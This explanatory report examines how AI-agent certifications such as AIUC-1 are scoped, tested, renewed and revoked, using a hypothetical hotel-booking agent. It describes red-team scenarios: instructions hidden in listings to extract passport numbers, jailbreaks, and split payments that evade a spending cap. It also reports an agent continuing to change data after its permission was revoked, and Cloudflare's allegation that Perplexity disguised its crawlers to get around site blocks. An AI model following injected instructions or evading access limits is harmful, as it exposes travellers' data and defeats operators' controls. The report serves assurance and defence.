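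The standard requires each operator to draw up a risk taxonomy, a graded list of the harms its agent could cause, and one of the quarterly tests covers high-risk outputs from that list. Examiners would therefore be more likely to test for mass reservations, the behaviour a hotel in Lisbon cares about most, if Roomwren had listed them as a risk. This gives Roomwren a good deal of influence over whether anyone tests for them.

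### Policies, settings and behaviour

To support the claim that its agent cannot spend more than €1,000, Roomwren could provide a written policy that sets the limit. The policy is evidence of what the company intends, but it would read the same if nobody had programmed the limit into the payment tool.

An auditor could go further and look at the tool's settings and logs. The settings might show a cap of €1,000, and the August log might show that the tool refused a charge of €1,340. Together, these would be evidence that the limit exists and has worked at least once. Sensiba advertises AIUC-1 as the only certification for agents that requires an auditor to review production code, configuration and logs before adversarial testing. Sensiba sells these audits, but reviewing the live system is a real improvement on reading policies.

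A tester could then ask the agent for a room that costs €1,800 and suggest paying in two instalments of €900. If the agent made both payments, the test would show that the tool checks each charge separately, a gap that the policy, settings and log had not revealed. An operator can fix that kind of fault in an afternoon once someone has found it.

Logs are better evidence than the agent's own explanations. Many AI models can write out their reasoning before they act, but AIUC advises against relying on this reasoning because it may not match the steps the model actually took. It prefers records of what the agent received, which tools it called and with what values, who approved the action and what happened next. For a disputed booking, these records would show whether the agent sent the traveller's passport number to the wrong address.

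The standard does not require all three kinds of evidence on every point. Some requirements are simply for documents, such as a record of where data is processed or a list of the laws that apply. Nobody can observe a plan for responding to a security breach in operation until there is a breach, although the company could at least rehearse it.

Other requirements have titles that are broader than the measures they list. One is about preventing the agent from leaking trade secrets and confidential information, but the only measure in its "should" list is guidance to users about what to keep out of the system. Detecting such information in the agent's outputs is optional. For intellectual property violations, the operator should document its model provider's protections, which may be no more than a clause promising to cover legal costs. Filtering copyrighted material is optional.

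Lenny Zeltser warns buyers in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documentation alone can satisfy controls in the Safety and Society domains. The July 2026 text confirms this for Society, where both requirements call for the model developer's test results and leave further detection of misuse optional. That is reasonable for Roomwren, which cannot test whether a model could help build a biological weapon. But the results describe the developer's model, and AIUC argues elsewhere in its filing that assessing the model alone cannot establish whether a deployed agent is properly controlled.

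Zeltser's warning applies less to Safety, where the July text calls for filters that block harmful and out-of-scope outputs, and for outside tests at least every three months. A buyer should still ask which tests the examiners ran, because some of them depend on the operator's own list of risks.

### What the testers do

Six of the 51 requirements call for outside testing of the agent. The tests, which in practice AIUC runs, cover resistance to attack, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, the operator's own listed risks, hallucinations and tool calls. To test resistance to attack, the testers use methods such as prompt injection, jailbreaking (attempts to talk the agent out of its rules) and simulated malicious use of its tools. For tool calls, they check whether the agent takes unauthorised actions, reaches restricted information or makes decisions beyond its intended scope.

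A tester could hide an instruction in a hotel listing for Roomwren to send the guest's passport number to another address. The tester might also ask the agent to open another traveller's booking. To see whether the agent invents answers, the tester might ask whether a hotel has step-free access when the listing doesn't mention it. These examples are invented, but each corresponds to a category in the standard.

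Companies describe the amount of testing in different ways. KPMG put aIQ Capture through "more than 900 technical tests", including tests for hallucinations and prompt injection. Schellman and Fieldguide refer to thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents, and Sensiba to thousands of adversarial prompts. These figures may not conflict, since one test could contain several prompts and a larger system needs more tests. They are also poor measures of rigour. A buyer could learn less from a thousand variations on one crude request for a password than from twenty attempts by someone who had studied how Roomwren's agent reads hotel listings.

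The standard's requirements and controls set no minimum number of scenarios and no pass rate. When a test of resistance to attack fails, operators are supposed to assign the failure to a named person, set a deadline based on its severity, and track the repair. This suggests that a failed test usually leads to a repair rather than refusal of a certificate. KPMG's announcement gives the number of tests the platform underwent, not the number it passed.

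A repaired failure is no reason to distrust a certificate, and an examination that found nothing to repair might be more worrying. But the buyer needs to see what failed and how it was repaired. AIUC recommends that the report on a deployment record the criteria for acceptance, the findings, the repairs and retests, and the remaining risk, so that the institution using the agent can decide whether that risk is acceptable. Suppose the report on Roomwren's agent recorded that 3 of 40 hidden instructions had extracted passport data, and that none of the 40 worked after a repair. A hotel could then decide, perhaps, not to accept passport numbers through the agent. It is harder to judge how far such results predict the agent's later behaviour.

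### Writing down the scope

A certificate can mislead even when every test was sound, if the reader cannot tell what the examiners tested. AIUC's filing lists what an assessment of an agent may need to define, including model versions, instructions, sources of information, memory, tools, permissions, points of human approval and financial limits. A usable scope statement for Roomwren might read:

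- Agent: Roomwren Booking Agent 4.2, on Roomwren's live servers, tested from 1 to 19 September 2026.
- Model: version 5.1 of the developer's model, with automatic updates switched off.
- Instructions: system prompt 31 (the standing instructions that Roomwren gives the model).
- Tools: hotel search, reservation and payment. The agent has no tool for changing existing bookings.
- Limits: €1,000 per booking and two unpaid reservations per traveller, which the tools enforce. The traveller approves every price before payment.
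- Data: the current traveller's name, dates, passport number and payment token. The agent keeps no memory between trips.
- Languages: English and Portuguese.
- Outside the scope: flights, group bookings, hotels outside Europe and the corporate edition.

By contrast, "AIUC-1 certified AI travel agents from Roomwren" is a vague statement. An engineering firm in Munich might read it and buy the corporate edition for its travelling staff, which has a limit of €10,000, reads employees' calendars and works in German. The firm would naturally assume that the certificate covers this edition, because nothing in the statement suggests otherwise. But the testers would have examined none of these features. The higher limit makes any mistake more expensive, and the calendar gives attackers a new place to hide instructions, because anyone can send an employee an invitation. Filters that worked on English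 and Portuguese text might also miss an attack in German.

The standard also requires operators to restrict public disclosure of technical details, including system configurations, because attackers can use them. This limits what Roomwren can publish, but publishing version numbers avoids most of the problem. A buyer who knows that the examiners tested system prompt 31 can ask whether it is still in use without reading it.

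Public announcements tend to be vague about scope. TechIntelPro describes UiPath's certificate as covering its AI agents, "including those in" three named products (Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents and Autopilot). The names help, but "including" leaves open whether other UiPath agents are covered, and customers can presumably set up the same product with very different tools. Because an announcement is not the certificate itself, a buyer should ask for the scope in the audit report. Zeltser recommends identifying the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered. He warns that a scope that refers only to "the agent" usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

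AIUC has since partly answered Zeltser's objection that vendors decide for themselves what counts as an agent and which one to submit. In its July 2026 filing, AIUC proposes that the Financial Stability Board's glossary define an agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can, with some autonomy, choose, order and carry out actions. It also distinguishes the agent from the "agentic system" around it, which includes the tools, data, permissions and human oversight. AIUC says it bases its own scoping on an agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment context.

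This answers half of the objection. The definition would make it hard to pass off a simple chatbot as an agent, and the list of components gives an auditor grounds to reject a scope that leaves out the payment tool. However, AIUC proposed the definition for someone else's glossary, and the requirements and controls in its own July release contain no such definition. A definition also wouldn't stop Roomwren from submitting its least risky agent and advertising the result under the company's name. Schellman describes starting with the riskiest agent as typical, but Roomwren could choose otherwise.

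### ISO/IEC 42001 and other marks

ISO/IEC 42001 certifies the organisation's management system, so it avoids the problem of choosing an agent. It still overlaps considerably with AIUC-1. If Roomwren replaced its model, for example, an auditor under either scheme could reasonably ask who had to approve the change and whether the records show that they did. Only AIUC-1 also requires a test of whether the agent can be tricked into splitting a payment.

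A management-system certificate is still worth having, because Roomwren will change its agent many times, and a company with a working procedure for reviewing changes is more likely to notice when one of them removes the spending limit. But the certificate doesn't show how the agent behaves. AIUC says in its filing that certificates held by a provider do not by themselves demonstrate that a specific use of AI is properly configured and controlled. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in this kind of assurance, though its argument also counts against relying too much on its own certificate. It distinguishes certification, which ordinarily shows conformity with a list of criteria, from an assessment of whether the controls suit a particular deployment and work there. It adds that neither should "imply a guarantee of safety".

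Some organisations hold both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates. KPMG and Fieldguide, for example, obtained ISO/IEC 42001 first. Zeltser advises buyers to look for both. Schellman suggests that a company with mature governance may want to start with ISO/IEC 42001, while one with strong technical safeguards but little formal governance may want to start with AIUC-1.

*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October that the AICPA, the main American body for accountants, had joined AIUC to offer a review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the offering as combining AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an older and widely used report on a service company's general controls. SOC 2 alone does not cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, so a buyer who receives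 the combined report will have to check which part supports the claim they care about.

The Cloud Security Alliance has drafted tiers of assurance for agents, the lowest of which is self-assessment. At that tier, nobody outside Roomwren would examine its agent, but Roomwren's signed statement could still be useful because a hotel might later hold it against the company. The tiers are a proposal, separate from the AIUC-1 mark that the alliance agreed to display in June 2026. A company must already have an entry in the alliance's STAR registry and an AIUC-1 certificate to add that mark, so the mark involves no further examination of the agent.

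## How long does a certificate hold, and which changes require a new one?

Suppose AIUC's testers finish examining Roomwren's booking agent on 19 September 2026, and AIUC issues a 12-month certificate a week later. In October Roomwren rewrites part of the agent's instructions, in November it starts taking requests in German, and in early December the developer replaces the model Roomwren rents. The certificate still has more than nine months left, but the agent that contacts the hotel in Lisbon is no longer the one the testers examined.

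Either a set date or a change in the agent can trigger renewal, the fresh examination that keeps a certificate valid. Set dates suit things that wear out gradually, such as car brakes, because a yearly inspection will find most worn brakes before they fail. An agent doesn't wear out, and if Roomwren left it alone, it would probably behave much the same next September as it does now. But Roomwren can change its model, instructions or tools in a day, so a rule for renewal after changes matters more than a short certificate term. Scheduled renewal is still useful because it can catch changes that nobody reported and lets testers try new methods of attack on an agent that hasn't changed.

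Existing guidance often calls for reassessment both at regular intervals and when a system changes significantly. Under a draft AI requirement from HITRUST, an American body that certifies companies' information security, organisations would have to assess a system's security before deploying a new model or significantly modified infrastructure, and at least once a year after that. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* call for independent audits at least every 12 months and in response to significant changes.

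### The terms on offer

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, a company that holds one. AIUC's July 2026 filing to the Financial Stability Board, *Response to Consultation*, confirms that reassessment is annual and that outsiders must test the agent at least every three months. ISO/IEC 42001 certification follows a three-year cycle, with surveillance audits about 9 to 12 months and 21 to 24 months after certification, according to startiso's online course lesson *Maintaining Compliance*. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current AI Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the European Union's terms.

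| Certificate | Longest term | Checks during the term or before an extension |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | 12 months | Outside tests of the agent at least every three months, and an annual reassessment |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Three years | Yearly surveillance audits of the company's procedures, and a recertification audit before expiry |
| EU AI Act, Article 44 | Five years for AI in certain regulated products, four years for certain sensitive uses | Reassessment before each extension |

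It is less clear what happens to an AIUC-1 certificate when an agent misses or fails a quarterly test. Fin describes the tests as necessary to keep the certificate valid, which suggests that a missed test would end it. Schellman says only that testing is quarterly, and the requirements attached to AIUC's own filing don't state the consequence. A missed test would breach the standard, so the auditor should notice it at the next annual assessment, but by then the certificate would be about to expire anyway. AIUC has a separate page on recertification, and a buyer who depends on the quarterly tests should ask AIUC to confirm the rule in writing.

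AIUC also updates the AIUC-1 standard every quarter, so a certificate in its eleventh month may be based on criteria that are three releases old. A buyer comparing two certified agents should check which version each one met.

### Whether the EU rules reach ordinary agents

Under Article 44 of the European Union's AI Act, a certificate can last up to five years for AI in products such as medical devices, and up to four years for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Certificates are issued by notified bodies, organisations that a national authority has designated to assess AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 44 unchanged.

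Even during these long terms, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The duty applies even if the same customer keeps using the modified system.

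The Omnibus postponed the requirements that these certificates would cover. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives operators a reason to launch early and describe later changes as minor.

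Very few ordinary agents will need one of these certificates. Booking hotel rooms is not a high-risk use under the Act, so the rule doesn't cover Roomwren's agent. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, but its provider would assess it without a notified body and so would have no certificate to renew. Within Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, currently involve notified bodies. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to other uses.

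The Omnibus mentions agents once, in a new list of codes describing the types of AI that a notified body is competent to assess. One code covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". This helps ensure that an assessor has the right expertise if, for example, the AI in a medical device is an agent, but it doesn't require agents to have certificates.

### What counts as a material change?

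In its filing, AIUC defines a material change as one "reasonably capable of altering" the risk of a use, the effectiveness of a control, the limits within which an institution approved the agent, or an earlier conclusion about it. AIUC proposed this definition as advice for banks and their regulators, and AIUC-1 itself leaves more to the operator. The standard requires Roomwren to list the changes that need formal approval, name someone to approve each one, and test them internally before release. Its examples include a change of model, material edits to the agent's main instructions, and changes that move test results by 10% in either direction. Neither requirement obliges Roomwren to bring in outside testers before the next quarterly test.

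A new model version is clearly a material change, because the model determines how the agent interprets every listing and request. If Roomwren moves from version 5.1 to 5.2, the earlier results on hidden instructions and invented answers come from a model it no longer uses. The €1,000 spending cap is less of a concern, because the payment tool enforces it regardless of the model's output. AIUC generally prefers targeted reassessment, in which examiners repeat only the tests a change could affect, as long as someone can show that the rest of the system is unaffected.

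Edits to the prompt vary much more. Correcting the spelling of "accommodation" doesn't need an examiner, but adding the single line "if the traveller is undecided, hold several options" could lead to eleven reservations and ten late cancellations. Roomwren could rerun a fixed set of tests after every edit and treat the edit as material if the results change. The 10% figure is too coarse for this. If the agent resisted all 40 hidden instructions before the edit and 37 afterwards, its score would fall by only 7.5%, but three of those instructions could now extract a passport number.

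Suppose Roomwren adds a second payment tool so that travellers can pay by bank transfer. This change is material even if every old test gives the same result, because none of those tests involved the new tool. The €1,000 cap is a setting in the existing tool and won't apply to transfers unless someone programs it into the new one. A transfer may also be harder to reverse than a card payment. The agent would be operating outside its approved limits, and AIUC recommends revisiting the approval before anyone uses the system more widely.

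Adding German takes the agent outside its certificate's scope, because the examiners tested it only in English and Portuguese. This may not involve changing the software. The model could probably read German all along, and Roomwren may just have started advertising in Munich. But AIUC's list of material changes includes new locations, customer groups and intended uses, so a change in who uses an agent can count even when its code is identical.

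Silent updates by the model's developer are the hardest case, because Roomwren can't report a change it doesn't know about. Roomwren has switched off automatic updates, but the developer might still adjust a safety filter that runs alongside the model. A contract could require advance notice, and AIUC includes such duties in the evidence a bank might collect. Roomwren could also send the model the same 50 questions every night and look for a shift in the answers. Since a model's answers vary a little anyway, this would catch large shifts better than small ones. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, auditors check that a developer's audit policies cover automated updates and retraining. Once Roomwren learns of an update, it should treat the update like any other new model version.

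### Tying a certificate to a configuration

A certifier could make changes easier to detect by including a digest of the agent's configuration in the certificate. Roomwren would record the model version, full prompt, tool definitions and settings in a file and compute the file's digest. If Roomwren later changed a single word of the prompt, the digest of the live configuration would no longer match the one in the certificate.

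The check would depend on Roomwren's honesty, because Roomwren would compute the live digest on its own servers. Roomwren also can't compute a digest of a model it rents. Its file would contain only the developer's version name for the model, so the digest would stay the same if the developer updated the model without changing the name. AIUC-1 mentions using checksums to verify models and monitoring tool definitions for unauthorised changes, but both are optional.

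An exact match is also too strict for everyday use, because correcting a spelling mistake would break it. The examiner could instead approve a range of changes in advance. Roomwren's range might include new European hotels, different greetings and any spending cap up to €1,000. It might also include minor model updates, if the agent first passes an agreed set of 200 tests. A new tool or language would not be covered and would require an outside examination.

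The AI Act uses the same idea for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider specified in advance and documented for the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications. But a provider could define the range of permitted changes so broadly that it includes versions nobody has tested. Changes that are harmless separately can also cause problems together. For example, a looser instruction about holding rooms and a faster reservation tool might each pass their tests, but an agent with both could reserve dozens of rooms before the traveller has chosen one.

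### How often is the running agent the tested one?

A simple calculation shows how quickly test results go out of date. Suppose that material changes arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per month, and that every *T* months testers examine whatever configuration is running. The chance that nothing material has changed by *t* months after a test is e^(−*rt*). Averaging this over the interval between two tests gives the share of time that the agent spends in the configuration last tested:

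(1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

With one change a month and quarterly tests, *rT* is 3 and the share is about 32%, or roughly 29 days in each quarter. With yearly tests, the share falls to about 8%.

| Average rate of material changes | Share with quarterly tests | Share with yearly tests |
|---|---|---|
| One every four months | 70% | 32% |
| One a month | 32% | 8% |
| Four a month | 8% | 2% |

These rates are illustrative, not measurements of real agents. The formula also assumes that changes are independent of one another and of the test dates, that Roomwren never returns to a tested configuration, and that each test takes no time and covers the whole agent.

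If Roomwren released all its changes together once a quarter, on a random day, the share of time its agent spends in a tested configuration would rise from 32% to 50%. Releasing them the day before each test would bring the share close to 100%, while releasing them the day after would bring it close to zero. A certifier could therefore cover much more of an agent's operating time with the same number of tests by asking operators to release major changes just before each test.

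When the share is low, the hotel is relying on Roomwren's own testing the rest of the time, even though the certificate was supposed to spare it from doing so. The agent isn't necessarily dangerous during that time, because some changes make an agent safer and Roomwren should have tested the important ones itself.

If outside testers examined every known change before release, only changes unknown to Roomwren would go unexamined. Suppose that one change in four is a silent update, and that the tests on the other three are too narrow to reveal it. Unexamined changes would then arrive once every four months on average, and with quarterly tests of the whole agent, it would be free of unexamined changes about 70% of the time. The tests on known changes would have to be quick, because full certification usually takes at least four weeks. An agent that changed every month and repeated the whole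 process each time would rarely have a current certificate.

### TRUSTe's missed reviews

A renewal rule is of little use if the certifier doesn't follow it. TRUSTe, an American company that ran an older scheme for websites, is a well-documented example. It sold privacy seals that websites displayed to assure visitors that they met certain standards, including those of a US law on children's privacy. TRUSTe told the public that it reviewed every client each year.

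In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused TRUSTe of failing to carry out these annual recertifications in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013. It also accused TRUSTe of misrepresenting its status. TRUSTe had become a for-profit company in July 2008, but according to the law firm Hunton, the FTC alleged that it kept recertifying many clients that still described it as a non-profit. If so, some of the reviews that did take place were not very thorough, since the reviewers missed or ignored a false statement about their own employer.

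TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to pay $200,000. A legal summary on JD Supra describes the payment as disgorgement (the surrender of improper gains) to the US Treasury, though news reports often called it a fine. TRUSTe also had to send the FTC annual sworn statements. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or who participates in its programmes.

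TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, expressed regret in a blog post that the company had not lived up to its own standards, but called the problems isolated and said that it had carried out reviews in a majority of cases. This is compatible with the FTC's figure of a thousand missed reviews, which would be 10% of 10,000 reviews due, or 40% of 2,500. Nobody can calculate the failure rate without knowing how many were due. At either rate, visitors could not tell from the seal whether a site had missed its review.

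### Spotting a lapsed renewal

Published test dates would make a similar failure at an AI certifier much easier to detect. If a registry listed the date of each quarterly test, the hotel's software could count the days since the last one and treat the certificate as lapsed after, say, 100 days. Researchers and journalists could count the overdue certificates across the registry, so a pattern of missed reviews might become public within months rather than years.

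AIUC recommends that banks keep a record with most of the information a hotel would need. The record would show the configuration covered, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of testing, any open findings, and whether the system is approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. AIUC makes a machine-readable format optional, but a hotel that has to answer a booking request within seconds could hardly use any other format.

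For now, buyers may have to request a report to find out which version of an agent was tested and when. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded in August that the coding tool Cursor had added AIUC-1 to the certifications on its security page, with certificates and reports available on request. A large customer can request the report and compare the version numbers with those it uses, but a hotel can't do this for every agent that tries to book a room.

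A date alone doesn't show whether the agent passed, and a careless or dishonest certifier could publish a false one. If the auditor or tester signed each entry separately, a false date would require two parties to lie. The certifier could also issue a signed statement that expires after 100 days and replace it only after the next test. If the test didn't take place, the statement would lapse and the hotel's software would reject it, so nobody at the certifier would have to act against a paying client.

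## How is a certificate revoked, and how do others find out?

A certificate that must be renewed expires automatically if the agent misses its tests. But Roomwren's booking agent could pass its tests in September and start causing trouble in October, with eleven months left on its certificate. The certifier would then have to revoke the certificate, or withdraw it before its term ends, and every hotel that might rely on it would have to find out.

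### Stolen keys and bad behaviour

Suppose a thief copies the private key that Roomwren's agent uses to sign its requests and can now book rooms in Roomwren's name. Roomwren will want the registry to cancel the key at once, and nobody has a reason to object. The registry only has to confirm that the request comes from Roomwren, because a competitor could otherwise shut the agent down with a false report. If Roomwren was wrong about the theft, it loses perhaps an hour of business and generates a new key. A change of operator needs the same quick procedure. If Roomwren sells the agent, the identity credential names the wrong company from the day of the sale, even though nobody has misbehaved.

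Withdrawing a conduct certificate is more contentious. Suppose ten hotels complain that the agent reserved rooms and cancelled them an hour before the deadline. Roomwren might reply that a thief made the bookings, or that the standard doesn't forbid late cancellations. Either could be true, and a six-person company could lose most of its customers if the certifier decides wrongly. The certifier therefore needs evidence and has to hear Roomwren's answer, which takes time.

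When an agent behaves badly, a registry should mark its conduct certificate as withdrawn but leave its identity credential in place. If the registry cancelled the credential, hotels would lose their means of recognising the agent they wanted to avoid, and Roomwren could return under a new domain name. A stolen key doesn't show that the agent behaves badly, although a certifier that vouched for Roomwren's security could reasonably ask how the thief got the key.

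### From complaint to reinstatement

A sound procedure for withdrawing Roomwren's conduct certificate might go like this:

1. The hotel in Lisbon reports the late cancellation to the certifier and attaches the agent's signed requests. One late cancellation is unremarkable, so the certifier checks whether other hotels have reported the same thing.
2. The certifier gathers evidence. It asks the other hotels for their records and tells Roomwren to preserve the agent's logs.
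3. If the harm could continue, the certifier suspends the certificate for a fixed period, say 14 days. The public entry reads "suspended, under investigation", so that nobody mistakes it for a finding of misconduct.
4. The certifier sends Roomwren the allegation, the evidence and the requirement that the agent may have broken, with a deadline for a reply. If it has suspended the certificate, this notice goes out at the same time.
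5. Someone who did not investigate the case decides it. The decision might be to dismiss the complaint, order a repair, narrow the certificate's scope or withdraw it.
6. The certifier publishes the decision, the date, the reason and the agent versions it covers, in a form that hotels' software can read.
7. Roomwren can appeal to people who took no part in the decision.
8. If Roomwren wins its appeal, or repairs the agent and passes new tests, the certifier reinstates the certificate. The old decision stays on record with the outcome beside it.

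Interim suspension is the hardest step to get right, because the certifier acts before it knows who is telling the truth. A mistaken suspension costs Roomwren two weeks of sales, while waiting could cost many hotels a night's income. A competitor who invented a complaint could not forge Roomwren's signature on a booking, so the certifier could suspend quickly once several unrelated hotels had produced signed bookings. This works only if the signature covers the booking itself, which Web Bot Auth leaves optional.

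### How the news reaches a hotel

The oldest method is a revocation list, a signed file of cancelled certificates that the issuer updates and relying parties download. If the hotel downloads the list every midnight and the issuer revokes Roomwren's certificate at nine in the morning, the hotel will keep accepting it for fifteen hours. If the download stops working and nobody notices, the hotel could keep accepting it for months.

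With an online status check, the hotel's software queries the issuer about one certificate while the agent waits, usually through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The answer can be very recent, but the hotel must decide what to do if the server doesn't respond. If it refuses the agent, a fault at the issuer stops every booking. If it accepts the agent, an attacker can defeat the check by blocking it. Web browsers generally allow the connection when the server doesn't respond, and Chrome stopped routine online checks in 2012, partly because they failed during attacks, when they were needed.

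Each check also reveals to the issuer which hotel is dealing with which agent, and when. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues a large share of the web's certificates, cited privacy when it shut down its OCSP service in 2025. A technique called stapling avoids this leak by having the agent obtain a recent signed status statement and present it with its certificate, so the hotel doesn't have to contact the issuer. The hotel must then refuse any agent that doesn't present a statement, because otherwise a revoked agent could leave it out.

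Short-lived credentials don't need a revocation list or a status query. To revoke one, the issuer stops renewing it, and it expires within a day or so. However, an outage at the issuer will also stop honest agents, and a wrongly set clock can make a valid credential look expired.

A public log, like the one Agent Name Service keeps for registrations, would stop a certifier from deleting or backdating an embarrassing revocation. But someone would still have to monitor the log, and existing web certificate logs record when authorities issue certificates, not when they revoke them.

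The draft X.509 agent profile combines most of these methods. Sharif recommends that relying parties check a certificate's status at every interaction, rather than once at the start of a session, because an agent can do a lot of damage between checks. Issuers should update the status they report within 60 seconds of a revocation and support stapling. Certificates should last 1 to 24 hours for an agent created for a single task, 7 to 30 days for one tied to a session, and 90 to 365 days for a permanent one. Sharif also recommends sending new certificates to public logs. A relying party must reject a request if any verification step fails, which presumably includes a status check that gets no answer.

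The profile also has an optional kill switch, a web address where someone can order the platform that manages an agent to halt it. The platform must stop the agent immediately and record who gave the order and why. If the address is unreachable, the platform must treat the agent as revoked, so an attacker can also stop the agent by taking the address offline. The agent can resume only under a new certificate.

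The kill-switch rules suit a stolen key better than a disputed complaint. They require a signed order but don't specify who may issue it, and they don't provide for notice to the operator or an appeal. They also work only if the platform obeys the order. If Roomwren managed its own agent, the order to stop would go to the company under suspicion.

### When the agent is already at work

A system can receive a revocation without the revocation taking effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a message about it, gets an acknowledgement from the receiving system, and then gets confirmation that the system has stored the message. Next, every gateway, a checkpoint that allows or refuses an agent's use of its tools, must start refusing. Finally, observers confirm that the agent has caused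 no further effects during a set period.

Liu and colleagues' main experiment used eight gateways, split between two receiving systems. They blocked the connection between one receiver and its four gateways, then revoked the agent's permission. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation message, but the four cut-off gateways still allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total. Each of the 112 calls created a real file or database entry. Once the connection was back, the gateways refused every call.

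The researchers fixed the half-and-half split in advance, so they warn against reading 112 out of 225 as an incident rate. The experiment shows that the issuer cannot detect such a fault from the evidence of the first four stages, because that evidence is identical whether or not the gateways have received news of the revocation. A registry that announces "revoked" as soon as the hotels' systems acknowledge its message could be wrong about half of them.

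A second experiment revoked an AI agent's permission in the middle of a task, just after its first tool call. The agent was working on files and databases. In 20 runs where the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent tried 31 more calls and the gateways refused them all. In 20 runs where the receivers had stored the revocation but the gateways had not all applied it, the agent made 344 more calls and changed data 145 times. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, an old and fairly weak model, and completed very few of its tasks, so the counts are weak evidence of how a current agent would behave. But the fault was in the gateways, so a better model would not have fixed it.

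For Roomwren, this means an agent halfway through reserving eleven rooms could still book the rest at any hotel whose software had not yet applied the revocation. The experiment revoked permission between calls, so it doesn't show what happens to a booking being processed when permission is revoked. Revocation also doesn't undo the five bookings already made, which someone would still have to cancel or pay for.

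Sending revocation notices by a second route helps gateways block stale calls. In simulations by Liu and colleagues with 1,000 gateways and 20% interference, fewer than one stale call per gateway got through when messages had an independent repair route, compared with about 50 when gateways periodically read a shared log. At 50% interference, the repair traffic exceeded the limit the researchers had set beforehand.

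### Adding up the delay

Relying parties remain exposed to a bad agent for the sum of three periods:

exposure = time to detect + time to decide + time to spread

If nobody checks a credential's status online, it keeps working after revocation until it expires. If revocations are spread evenly over a credential's lifetime, it stays usable after revocation for half that lifetime on average. That is 45 days for a 90-day credential, 12 hours for a 24-hour one, and six months for a 12-month conduct certificate that hotels never recheck.

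How much a shorter certificate lifetime helps depends on what causes the rest of the delay. The detection and decision times below are invented, but the contrast between them is realistic. Roomwren would probably notice strange bookings on its account quickly, but each hotel sees only its own late cancellation and may never suspect a pattern.

| Case | Detect | Decide | Exposure with a 90-day credential | Exposure with a 24-hour credential |
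|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | 1 day | 12 hours | 46.5 days | 2 days |
| Mass reservations | 60 days | 10 days | 115 days | 70.5 days |

The shorter credential cuts exposure to the stolen key by about 96%, but cuts exposure to the mass reservations by only 39%. Even a one-minute credential would leave 70 days of exposure to the mass reservations. The issuer would renew the 24-hour credential 60 times in the 60 days before anyone notices the pattern, because it would have no reason to refuse.

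In misconduct cases, a certifier can do more by speeding up the earlier stages. If hotels pooled their complaints and spotted the pattern in 20 days instead of 60, exposure would fall by 40 days, nearly as much as with the shorter credential. Suspending the certificate one day after detection, instead of waiting ten days for a decision, would cut another nine days.

### How Perplexity lost its Verified status

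In August 2025 Cloudflare removed Perplexity, an AI search company, from its list of verified bots. Both companies published accounts. According to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), the case began when customers complained that Perplexity could still read their pages. They had told its crawlers to stay away using robots.txt (the file in which a website gives instructions to bots) and had set up firewall rules to block them.

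Cloudflare registered several new domains that no search engine had indexed and nobody had an obvious way to discover. It added a robots.txt file forbidding all bots and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. It then asked Perplexity's service about the sites and received detailed answers about their contents.

Cloudflare alleged that when websites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, Perplexity switched to traffic that looked like an ordinary person's browser and came from addresses it had not published. Cloudflare estimated this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, on top of 20 to 25 million declared requests. When Cloudflare blocked the undeclared traffic, Perplexity's answers became less specific, which suggests this traffic had supplied the details. Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, which read the robots.txt file and stopped.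 Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from the verified list and added rules to block the undeclared traffic for its customers, including those on free plans.

Perplexity's reply, *Agents or Bots?* (2025), argued that its software fetches a page only when a person asks a question that needs it, and doesn't store the page or train on it, so rules for crawlers shouldn't apply. Perplexity compared this with Google's tools that fetch pages for users and put the user's request ahead of robots.txt. It also argued that Cloudflare had blamed it for someone else's traffic. Perplexity said the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a company that rents out remote browsers, and that its own share was under 45,000 a day. It added that Cloudflare had obscured its methods and declined to answer questions.

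The BrowserBase argument could be right about the volume and still leave the test results unexplained. Perplexity did not address the test domains in its reply, and its answers about them must have come from somewhere. The requests behind those answers could have been among the 45,000 a day that it acknowledged. If so, Cloudflare greatly exaggerated the scale, but some of Perplexity's traffic still got around a block. The argument about users raises a serious question about what robots.txt should cover, but it doesn't explain why a service that a website has turned away should return looking like an ordinary browser. Cloudflare said only that it had identified the traffic with machine learning and network signals, which is too little for an outsider to check the 3 to 6 million figure.

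Cloudflare investigated the complaint, judged it and announced the result itself, whereas a neutral reviewer could have asked both companies for their logs. Cloudflare's post describes no warning to Perplexity before the removal and no way to appeal.

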